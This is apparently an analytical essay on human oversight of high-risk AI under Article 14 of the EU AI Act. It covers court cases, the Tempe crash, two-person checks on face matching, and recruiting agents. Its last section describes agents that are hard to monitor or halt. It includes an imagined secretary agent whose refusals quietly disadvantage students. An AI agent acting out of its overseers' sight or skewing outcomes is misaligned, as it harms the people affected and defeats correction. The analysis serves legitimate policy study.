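Green draws a more radical conclusion from the evidence, that policies on human oversight of government algorithms are harmful as well as ineffective. He surveyed 41 policy documents and found that they take for granted that people can oversee the algorithms. Most of the research suggests people can't. A government agency that promises human oversight can adopt an algorithm that would otherwise have met resistance. If the algorithm then causes harm, the blame falls on the front-line employee who was supposed to catch the error, not on the managers who bought the system or the company that sold it.

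One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, so it required a written warning with the scores and relied on judges' discretion. It also held that the score must not determine the sentence, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one anyway. Green sees a contradiction. There is no point in using the score if it may only support a sentence the judge would have reached without it. But if it is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and the court's reassurance that it does not determine them is then meaningless.

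Green proposes "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. Green argues that the agency should improve or stop using a system that nobody trusts without frequent human corrections.

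The history of a widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supports part of this. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the program before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that a later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians were present throughout, but each saw one patient at a time and could not judge the program's overall performance, so it took a statistical study to expose the fault.

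Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is less one-sided than Green suggests. People have caught machine errors, and research keeps improving our understanding of when they do. Green himself cites a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the mistakes made by a child welfare screening tool. This reply rebuts the claim that oversight can't work, but it gives little support to a law that requires oversight everywhere, because an employer can't tell from a few successes whether its own recruiters will catch errors.

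Fink and others answer that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. AlgoSoc's account of a workshop on humans in the loop lists other reasons, such as dignity, taking responsibility and usefully slowing a process down. These reasons can justify a human role even where overrides add errors. But the same list includes signalling, by the human's mere presence, that some regulatory work has been done, which is what Green complains about. The other purposes also don't help with Article 14(2), which requires oversight to aim at reducing risks.

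The best defence of the Act is that it treats oversight as an added safeguard, not a substitute for a sound system. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider whose design makes it ineffective has broken the law and can't blame the overseer. Green criticised policies that often required little more than a human with the final say. Article 14 demands more, so on paper the criticism is somewhat weaker against it. In practice, that depends on someone checking whether oversight works, because a provider that never measures hit rates and false alarms can go on calling its oversight effective.

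Some of Green's critics and supporters hold similar views on this point. Gaube and colleagues, who want to make oversight work, agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control and gives people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the Act wrongly assumes oversight can always succeed, and that each high-risk use should be tested to see whether people can use good advice and correct bad advice. The Joint Research Centre draws a similar lesson from its own experiment. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from reliance on individual overseers to an integrated system that continuously monitors outcomes and gives decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

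Green has less direct evidence for his claim about legitimacy than for his claim about performance. He infers the legitimacy claim from policy documents and court reasoning, and it is difficult to know which systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised a human in charge. Still, there is a real incentive to make that promise. A software company can advertise that "the recruiter always decides", which is true and reassuring, without knowing whether the recruiter's decisions improve or worsen the result.

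## The powers to disregard, override, reverse and stop

A recruiter can "always decide" only if she has the means to carry out her decisions. Article 14(4)(d) and (e) list those means. The Act doesn't define the verbs it uses there, but in their ordinary meaning they describe six powers, four in point (d) and two in point (e). The examples again assume that the ranking software sends the rejection emails itself.

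| Power | What the overseer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | Keeps it out of a task altogether | The recruiter reads every application for an interpreter's post herself, because the software company never tested such CVs |
| Disregarding | Leaves the output as it is but gives it no weight | She ignores the scores and reads the CVs in order of arrival |
| Overriding | Replaces the output with her own | She changes "reject" to "invite" for the applicant ranked 212th |
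| Reversing | Undoes an output that has already taken effect | She withdraws a rejection and reopens the application |
| Intervening | Changes how the system works while it keeps running | She holds back all emails while the scoring continues |
| Halting in a safe state | Ends the operation without causing further harm | She stops a faulty run after 90 of 385 rejections; the software keeps the other 295 unsent and lists the 90 recipients |

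Disregarding a score works only while the score is advisory. If the software acts on the score, the recruiter has to override the result before the email goes out. An advisory score that she ignores still stays on file, and a hiring manager may rely on it later. Stopping the run protects the 295 applicants who have not been emailed, but the other 90 need their results reversed, and by then one of them may have accepted another job.

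Some effects can't be reversed. An insulin pump can't remove a dose it has delivered, although a doctor can treat the low blood sugar that follows. AESIA, which uses such a pump as an example in its guide, wants a doctor to validate or adjust each proposed dose before the patient receives it. For high-risk systems generally, it advises against letting the system act first and relying on a person to reverse the result, because the damage to people's rights may be hard to undo. This goes further than Article 14, which requires advance confirmation only for biometric matches, but it is sensible wherever a mistake is permanent.

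Point (d) joins its verbs with "or", so a provider could argue that any one of these powers is enough. That is plausible for software that only gives advice. Sterz and colleagues similarly think that a tool for assessing university applications may need only a way to overrule its output and report problems, whereas a factory robot might need a stop button or manual control. The argument fails if the one power provided doesn't affect what the system does, as when the recruiter may "disregard" an email that has already been sent. The draft European standard on oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding, reversing and moving to a safe state.

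### When stopping is dangerous

If the ranking software stops, applicants wait a little longer, but some other systems do harm when they stop. A car that halts in the fast lane obstructs the cars behind it, and a ventilator that stops no longer supplies the patient with air. In a power grid, generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, so switching off the software that balances them could cause a blackout. The negotiators dropped Parliament's exception for such cases, so what the Act requires in them depends largely on how "safe state" is interpreted.

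The safe state depends on the system and need not be a standstill. A car might pull onto the hard shoulder, and a ventilator might switch to a fixed breathing rhythm and sound an alarm to call staff. A power grid might switch to a simpler control program that keeps supply and demand in balance. The provider has to choose this state in advance and make sure the system can reach it when the AI has failed, so the fallback can't depend on the AI's faulty output. If the fallback is a person, that person needs a warning and enough time to take over.

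Uber's self-driving test cars handled one such handover fairly well. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the system warned the driver before the car left the area Uber had mapped. If the driver didn't take over, the system sounded a second alert and gradually slowed the car. After a sudden fault, however, the alert came only as the system switched off.

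AESIA recommends that every system have a means of immediate deactivation and a plan for continuing the work it supports. For the employer, the plan could be as simple as having enough staff to read the CVs.

### Enough time to act

A control is useful only if the overseer can use it before the harm occurs. Counting from the moment when a person could first notice the danger, the condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to halt < time until harm

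Suppose the software sends all 385 rejections after an hour unless the recruiter objects. If she checks every applicant, she has about nine seconds each to open the CV, judge it and click. Halting takes no time because her objection takes effect at once, but detection and decision alone take longer than nine seconds. Sterz and colleagues treat the extreme case, an override available for only a split second, as a loss of causal power.

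*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks. The check for manual override is to confirm that a person can take control at any time during operation. The paper classes this as a check on process and design, not as an empirical test, so a system might pass even if nobody could use the override in time.

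### The Tempe crash

The NTSB's timeline of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is detailed enough to test the time condition. (Article 14 would not directly govern such a car even in the EU, which approves road vehicles under separate laws.) An Uber test car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour at night when a woman pushed her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The driver |
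|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the woman in view |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
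| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The system had never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

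According to the NTSB, the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 miles per hour. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late even for a driver who braked instantly. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would hardly have helped either. About 19 minutes earlier, the same driver had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was switching off. If she had responded equally fast this time, she would have needed a warning about five seconds before impact to stop the car. By then the system had detected something but had not identified it as a danger.

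A driver watching the road could have met the time condition. The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. Uber had tried to shorten the time between noticing a hazard and acting by telling drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The weak point was detection, which depended entirely on a person staying alert while the car drove itself. This driver had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB considers people very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare.

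Uber had also removed safeguards that did not depend on her attention. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, the system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Slowing the car was enough, because it gave the pedestrian time to get across. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real figure might be lower, but no human could have responded reliably in 1.4 seconds.

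Uber suppressed braking for one second because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The driver was supposed to take control during that second, but it was too short for a person to do so. After the crash, Uber dropped the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

### Where nobody could react in time

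Some systems act too fast for even an attentive person to prevent a harmful action. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight and has no exception for these systems. On a strict reading, nobody can effectively oversee such a system, so the provider is not allowed to sell it. The words "when technically feasible" in paragraph 3 don't clearly help the provider, because they qualify its duty to build in oversight measures, not the requirement that oversight be effective.

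But the strict reading would have the strange result of ruling out a system that prevents accidents faster than any human could, while allowing a slower one that leaves the same task to a person who often fails. It also implies that oversight must take place during each action. A doctor can instead oversee an insulin pump by setting the limits within which it chooses doses, studying the results over several days, and taking the patient off it if the results look wrong. This can reduce the pump's risks substantially even if nobody could catch a single bad dose in time.

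The Act should probably be read as allowing a provider to sell such a system if automatic safeguards reduce the fast-developing risks to an acceptable level and people can effectively oversee the rest. For the pump, a fixed maximum dose could be one such safeguard. Articles 9 and 15, on risk management and robustness, would determine how good these safeguards must be. However, a provider could not count a person as the safeguard against a harm that happens before the person can act, so Uber's one-second suppression of braking would fail this test.

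A software company could abuse this reading by claiming that nobody can review its rejection emails in real time, when it could easily delay them for a day. Speed should excuse the lack of human intervention only where slowing the system down would defeat its purpose or create more risk. The draft standard has a clause for when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, so its drafters evidently expect such cases, but a standard can't override the Act. No court has settled the question, since Article 14 does not apply yet.

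### Permission to press the button

An employer can weaken an override without changing the software. Suppose the recruiter needs her manager's approval to move an applicant up the list, and he replies two days later, when the interviews are full. The time to decide includes that wait, so the override comes too late even though it takes only one click. Or suppose the employer counts each override against her in her annual review. She then has the power to override but is discouraged from using it, like advisers in some of the Polish job centres. Sterz and colleagues point out that even having to file a report can deter people from overriding when they doubt that they could explain themselves well. A recruiter may be in that position when she senses that a score is wrong but can't yet say why.

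Employers have legitimate reasons to control overrides, since mistaken ones add errors and a recruiter might use them to favour people like herself. An employer could deal with this by reviewing overrides afterwards, along with a sample of the scores she accepted, so that agreeing with the software isn't always the easier option. It could also let any overseer stop the system without approval and require approval only to restart it. A needless stop delays a recruitment department by perhaps an afternoon. Where stopping is expensive or dangerous, requiring a second opinion may be justified if there is time to get one.

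The employer decides whether to suspend the system altogether. Article 26(5) requires it to do so when it has reason to think there may be a risk, even without proof that the software has harmed anyone. A recruiter who finds strong candidates with career breaks at the bottom of her list can set that list aside, but her colleagues will go on using theirs until someone with authority over the whole system acts. Article 26(5) does not specify who that should be or how the recruiter's warning should reach them. If the employer hasn't settled this beforehand, the duty to suspend may arise much later than it should.

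The employer also has to fill its posts in the meantime. If it has no other way to process applications, it will be tempted to conclude that it doesn't yet have sufficient grounds to suspend. A hospital whose ventilators run on suspect software has a harder problem, because switching them off could kill the patients. The hospital's duty to suspend can hardly require more than moving patients to other equipment as quickly as is safe.

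### Knowing when to press it

In 1979, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had the power and authority to override its safety system, and made an accident worse by doing so. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts how a valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core, and the tank from which the operators inferred it stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

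Extra time doesn't help much if the information is misleading. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The pilots had several minutes to recover by lowering the nose. But the nose was soon so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to make things worse. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish also mentions panic, poor communication and lack of practice in manual flying, so better instruments might not have been enough.

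A stop button on the ranking software has the same limitation on a smaller scale, because a recruiter who doesn't know the usual range of scores can't tell when to press it. Point (e) requires the provider to make stopping possible but doesn't mention the signs that the system should be stopped. The overseer has to get those signs from the understanding and monitoring required by point (a), so a provider would do well to list them in the instructions, next to the description of the stop button.

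### Who takes the blame

Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology. After Three Mile Island, newspapers blamed "human error", meaning error by the operators rather than by the people who had designed the control room or put off repairs. In aviation, American rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft even when software does most of the flying. Under its certification, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilot appears to be at fault if the handover goes wrong.

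Elish expected something similar after Tempe, and the criminal cases largely matched her expectation. An Arizona prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

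She did have some control, so she is not a pure example. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. But it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. Uber rarely reviewed the footage from its driver-facing cameras, and about five months before the crash it had begun sending out one person per car instead of two. It was fair to blame the driver for watching television, but it is harder to defend her being the only one to receive a criminal penalty, even given that criminal liability requires more than contributing to an accident.

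Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its display led technicians to believe it had not delivered a dose when it had. The blame went to the manufacturer, which Elish attributes partly to the delay before the accidents became public, by which time investigators had spent months looking for the cause. When a failure becomes public at once, the most obvious suspect is the person at the controls.

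Overseers may also blame themselves. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants who could choose between actions felt more responsible than those who could not, even though every action in the last flight led to a crash. Some of this feeling may have come from the nine earlier flights, which did offer a good choice. But a recruiter with several ways to override a system could similarly come to feel responsible for a fault that no override would have corrected.

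## The two-person check on biometric identification

For most systems, Article 14 gives overseers the power to step in but doesn't require the deployer to wait for their approval. For remote biometric identification systems, paragraph 5 prohibits the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

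Suppose a football club's ceiling cameras film a man throwing a flare, and software matches his face to a name in the club's database of known troublemakers. Before the club bans the person named, two people must each compare the footage with the stored photograph. Recital 73 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) bases this rule on the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The recital allows one reviewer to be the person operating the system. It also allows the two to come from different organisations, so a club with only one trained reviewer could borrow a second from a security company.

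The duty falls first on the provider, whose oversight measures must "ensure" that the deployer takes no action without the two confirmations. An instruction in the manual might not be enough if the software could easily withhold the name until both reviewers have answered.

### Which systems the rule covers

The rule applies to the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out three conditions for a system to fall under that point. Its purpose must be to identify people biometrically, it must do so without their active involvement, and it must compare their data with a reference database. In the examples, whether a system is covered depends heavily on whether people are actively involved.

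| Remote biometric identification | Outside the definition |
|---|---|
| Ceiling cameras in a stadium, used to identify offenders after an incident | A camera at the stadium entrance that looks for banned visitors as they step in front of it |
| Software that compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a database | Software that compares a suspect's custody photograph with a database |
| A border gate that also searches a criminal database for the traveller's face | A border gate that only compares the traveller's face with the passport |

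This boundary doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong match from a custody photograph could connect an innocent person with someone else's crime, yet Article 14(5) would not require a second reviewer. The European Commission even excludes from the definition a check of visitors against a terrorism watchlist at the entrance to a fenced-off square, provided that the visitors know about the check and have to face the scanner. Having people knowingly face a camera addresses the worry about covert surveillance but doesn't make the match more accurate.

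### The exemption for police and border authorities

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the main uses of biometric identification. Of the European Commission's seven examples of systems within point 1(a), four concern finding offenders or suspects. The exemption could therefore remove much of what the rule would otherwise cover.

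However, the exemption has to come from law, so a police force that is short of staff cannot exempt itself. The football club also remains bound by the two-person check when it acts for its own purposes, because the Act defines law enforcement as work done by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf.

The best argument for the exemption is urgency. If a station camera picks up an abducted child at night, waiting for a second trained reviewer could mean losing her. Police also face controls that a private user, such as a football club, does not. Real-time identification in public places for law enforcement needs authorisation from a court or an independent authority, normally in advance, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35* page. The Act also forbids police to make decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a remote identification system.

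But a judge who authorises the police to search for someone does not check whether the person they later stop is the right one. The ban on relying solely on the system's output still allows a single officer to glance at the screen and agree. It is odd to allow the police a weaker check than the club, because a police mistake can deprive someone of their liberty, which is worse than missing a season of football.

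Most police work, such as identifying a suspect in footage of last month's burglary, can wait for a second opinion, and the Dutch police already get one. In 2017, the manager of their facial recognition system told Biometric Update that two trained experts independently reviewed possible matches (*Dutch police use Safran facial recognition technology to help identify suspects*). Under the current procedure in the Dutch Algorithm Register, two experts compare the faces without knowing the case or seeing each other's results. A possible match then goes to two more experts, who also work independently. Even then, the result may serve only as a lead for further investigation.

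The workload of a second check seems manageable. NL Times reports that Dutch police submitted 1,693 images in 2023, fewer than five a day. Of these, 1,033 were good enough to compare and 424 led to an identification, though the figures don't show how many identifications were correct. A national law could reasonably exempt emergencies and require the second check as soon as possible afterwards, but an exemption for all police searches is much harder to justify.

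### How much a second reviewer adds

The value of the second person depends on the word "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm the same false match in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of cases. If the errors are correlated, the rate is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is each reviewer's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. If the second reviewer always follows the first, the rate stays at 20%, and the deployer has paid for a second salary without any gain in accuracy.

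A second reviewer also rejects some true matches. Suppose each reviewer confirms 85% of true matches, and the software returns 100 matches, 90 of them false. The table assumes the same correlation between reviewers for true and false matches.

| Reviewers | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or two if the second always follows the first | 18 of 90 (20%) | 8.5 of 10 (85%) | 68% |
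| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 10.8 of 90 (12%) | 7.9 of 10 (79%) | 58% |
| Two, independent | 3.6 of 90 (4%) | 7.2 of 10 (72%) | 33% |

Even when the two reviewers work fully independently, a third of the confirmed matches are wrong, which is a good reason to treat a confirmed match as a lead, as the Dutch police do. That share depends heavily on how many false matches the software sends to the reviewers, which depends partly on how similar two faces must be to trigger an alert. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group, complains in its court challenge to biometric video surveillance in Frankfurt (*Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main*, 2026) that no binding rules govern this threshold.

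The two-person check still has an advantage over ordinary human oversight. A recruiter who overrides a correct score can create a new error of the same kind, but a reviewer under Article 14(5) can only stop a match from taking effect. Her mistakes may let an offender go unidentified, but they cannot put an innocent person under suspicion. Anyone who thinks wrongful suspicion is much worse than a missed offender has reason to accept losing some true matches.

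### How well people match faces

An error rate of 20% is realistic for untrained people comparing faces. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) asked people to judge 80 pairs of unfamiliar faces, half of which showed the same person. They tested 113 people in one session and another 83 over three weeks. On the first attempt, participants wrongly accepted 21% of the non-matching pairs in one experiment and 23% in the other, even with no time limit. In the single session, everyone judged the same 80 pairs three times, and by the third round they wrongly accepted about 30% of the non-matching pairs. A reviewer may therefore confirm more false matches at the end of a long shift than at the start.

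In the experiments, two people's answers to the same pairs had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.54. This is close to the middle row of the table, but it covers all answers, and people who are usually right will agree for that reason alone. At the accuracy of the first experiment, two viewers whose mistakes were completely independent would still show a correlation of about 0.4 in their yes-or-no answers. The correlation between their errors on false matches is probably well below 0.5, though it can't be determined from the published figures. When the same person answered twice, the correlation was 0.65 to 0.75, so a second person adds more than a second look by the same person.

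Carragher and Hancock also averaged two people's answers. In the three-week experiment, this reduced wrongly accepted pairs from 23% to between 18% and 19%. Article 14(5) requires both people to confirm a match, so it should stop more false matches than averaging does, but also reject more true ones.

Real searches are harder than these tests, because the software picks out the people who look most like the person in the photograph. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used a commercial program to find lookalikes among more than a million Australian passport photographs. Participants had 18 seconds to decide whether a person appeared in a list of eight candidates. Half the lists included the person.

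| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport officers who used the software at work | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

The passport officers had served for eight years on average but did no better than people who had never used the software. Years of service had no relation to accuracy in either professional group. The examiners chose the wrong face less often than everybody else but missed the right one just as often. Only seven examiners took part, so their exact error rate is uncertain, but *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) also puts the average error rate of professional examiners in such simulations at around 30%. It adds that the photographs in those studies were better than the blurred or badly lit images typical of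 criminal investigations.

Current programs make fewer mistakes than the old software in the 2015 study, but that doesn't necessarily make the reviewers' task easier. The false matches that a better program still returns are likely to be closer lookalikes. Both reviewers will be looking at the same two similar faces, which is a source of correlation between their errors that no interface can remove.

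Evidence from live police use is thinner. The London officers in Green's example, who overestimated the share of correct matches threefold, were presumably wrong about two in three of the matches they accepted. That is close to the first row of the table, but partly by luck, because the 90 false matches are an assumption. Officers on a street also have to decide while the person is walking away. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes, in its title, the most worrying effect in those conditions. Although urgency is a reason to exempt the police from waiting, it is therefore also a reason to distrust a single officer's confirmation.

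### What makes two checks separate

The Act does not define "separately". Under Recital 73, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it "could be sufficient" for the system to record the two verifications automatically in its logs. A deployer might conclude that two clicks from two accounts are enough. The electrical engineering association VDE reads the rule more strictly in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), which refers to two people who "independently verify" the identification. This reading fits the text better, because each person has to verify the match as well as confirm it, and someone who merely endorses a colleague's answer has not verified the match. The draft European standard also has a clause on the independence of reviewers.

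The simplest requirement is that neither reviewer sees the other's answer before giving her own. The Dutch police also keep their experts from knowing who else is working on the case, so a junior reviewer can't defer to a senior one. The reviewers may discuss the match once the system has stored their first answers.

Hiding the reviewers' answers from each other does not make their checks independent if both see the software's verdict. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) reports that people found it harder to overrule a wrong label than to reach the right answer with no label. According to *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), masks made reviewers less accurate and more dependent on the algorithm, but no less confident. Two reviewers could therefore both feel sure of their own judgement even though they took it from the software.

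A reviewer should therefore give a first answer without seeing a similarity score. She will still know that the software proposed the match, unless the deployer mixes in pairs it knows don't match. She also doesn't need to know what the suspect is accused of, since that can't help her compare two faces.

The Italian police face recognition system returns 50 candidates in order of similarity, each with a percentage, from a database of more than ten million images. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, reproduced its interface for 180 untrained people. When the right person was absent from the list, participants wrongly picked someone less often if they saw several faces at once than if they saw them in fours or one at a time. Participants had to memorise the face first, so the result may not carry over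 to reviewers who compare two photographs side by side. But it suggests that two reviewers who see the same screen layout could both make the errors it encourages.

Pairing different kinds of reviewer might help more. Super-recognisers have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, although researchers still don't know exactly how much better they are than average (*Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, 2026). In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), many of their errors were confident judgements that two different people were the same person. Trained forensic examiners never made that error and called nearly 10% of comparisons inconclusive. A super-recogniser and an examiner would probably make fewer of the same mistakes than two super-recognisers, though nobody seems to have tested such pairs under the rule that both must confirm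 a match.

The deployer should test how well the two verifiers match faces, whoever they are. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) reports that some people match faces almost perfectly while others barely do better than chance. Carragher and Hancock note that short training courses raise accuracy by about 6% at best and sometimes not at all. A certificate and ten years in the job are therefore poor evidence of the "necessary competence" that Article 14(5) requires.

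Deployers also need a rule for disagreements. Suppose one reviewer confirms a match, another rejects it, and the club asks a third. If the third confirms, two people have separately confirmed the match, which appears to satisfy the wording of Article 14(5). If the reviewers are independent and each accepts 20% of false matches, asking a third after a disagreement raises the share of false matches that get through from 4% to 10.4%. A club that kept asking until it had two confirmations would eventually get them for almost any face. The sensible reading is that a rejection blocks action unless new evidence turns up, such as a clearer image. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Computer assists NFI experts in comparing faces in photographs* (2022) describes a sounder use of a third person, in which three experts always review the faces independently.

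### A rule that someone can count

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that requires a fixed number of people to check an output before anyone acts on it. This requirement is easier to enforce than a duty to enable "proper" understanding, because an inspector can check a football club's logs to see whether two people confirmed a biometric match before the club issued a ban.

The logs can't show as easily whether both reviewers examined the faces. A reviewer who studies them for a minute leaves the same entry as one who copies her colleague's answer, except perhaps for the time between opening the image and clicking. To find out how many false matches a pair lets through, the club would have to slip known false matches into their work and count how many they confirm. Article 14(5) does not require this test, and it sets no maximum error rate for the pair.

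## Oversight of AI agents

Two people can check a face match because the software stops and waits for them, but an AI agent usually works without anyone approving each step. It breaks a goal into steps, uses other software to carry them out, and adjusts its plan based on the results. The Act has no separate category for such systems, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent meets the Act's definition of an AI system, so Article 14 applies to it whenever it is high-risk.

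Suppose the employer replaces its ranking software with a recruiting agent. A recruiter asks it for ten interviews with qualified nurses by Friday. The agent searches professional networks and the employer's CV database, finds 400 people, selects 60, writes to them, answers their questions and books interviews with ten. This takes about 3,000 steps, counting every search, score, draft, message and calendar entry, but the recruiter sees only a calendar with ten names in it.

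### When an agent is high-risk

Some of these steps would be exempt if a company sold them as separate products. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats software that only schedules interviews, or only acknowledges applications, as performing a narrow procedural task. Software that searches online platforms and produces a shortlist is high-risk. The Commission would assess linked actions as a whole when they serve a high-risk purpose together, so the entire recruiting agent is high-risk, including its scheduling. A scheduler is exempt only if it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing to the assessment of candidates.

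An employer could easily break that condition by accident. The Commission's example of an exempt scheduler lets candidates ask for a sign language interpreter or a longer interview. If an agent uses one shared memory for scheduling and ranking, that request could still be there when it ranks the same people for a second round. Nannini and colleagues summarise February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority, which wants organisations to keep an agent's memory separate for each purpose.

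Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an employer that builds its own agent may become the provider, as may one that adapts a chatbot to rank applicants. If the employer builds on a general-purpose assistant, the assistant's original maker may also have a provider's duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026) read the draft guidelines as treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in all its materials.

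### What happens to the five abilities

Under Article 14(4)(a), overseers must first be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, which is hard when its competence is uneven. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal. Models have advanced a great deal since, but that loss came from moving the same system to different users. Similarly, a recruiting agent's test results may not carry over to an employer with different candidates and software.

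Point (a) also requires monitoring. The recruiter would need more than eight hours to read all 3,000 steps at ten seconds each, and by then the agent would have sent its messages.

Even if she read every step, she might not see what went wrong. Suppose the agent writes to all 60 candidates at seven in the evening, follows up once, and gives the slots to the first ten who accept. Every message is polite, every booking is correct, and taking the quickest replies is a reasonable way to fill a calendar by Friday. But nurses on the night shift answer the next day, when the slots are gone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with an imagined secretary agent that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision.

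The finished calendar encourages automation bias, the subject of point (b), because it shows ten suitable nurses and none of the other 390 people, which gives the overseer no reason to doubt it. To interpret the calendar correctly, as point (c) requires, the overseer has to trace it back through the steps that produced it. For example, if the agent misread a candidate's foreign diploma early on, that one mistake explains why the candidate received neither a message nor an interview.

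By the time the recruiter finds the mistake, overriding it (point (d)) takes more than a single click. She can raise the candidate's score, but she can offer an interview only by cancelling someone else's, and that person may already have arranged a day off. She also cannot take back a message that somebody has read. The longer an agent runs, the more later actions depend on an earlier one, so an error gets harder to correct even when each action could be undone on its own.

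Stopping the agent under point (e) is technically simple. But if it has just offered the same slot to two candidates, an immediate halt would leave both waiting for a reply. To reach a safe state, the software would have to pass its open offers to a person.

### Does Article 14(4) assume too much control?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes a form of control that is hard to establish over agents, in which people can follow the relevant behaviour in real time and it is technically feasible to halt or reverse an agent's actions. A kill switch that shuts a system down on certain triggers works only if someone can specify the triggers in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in a new situation. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

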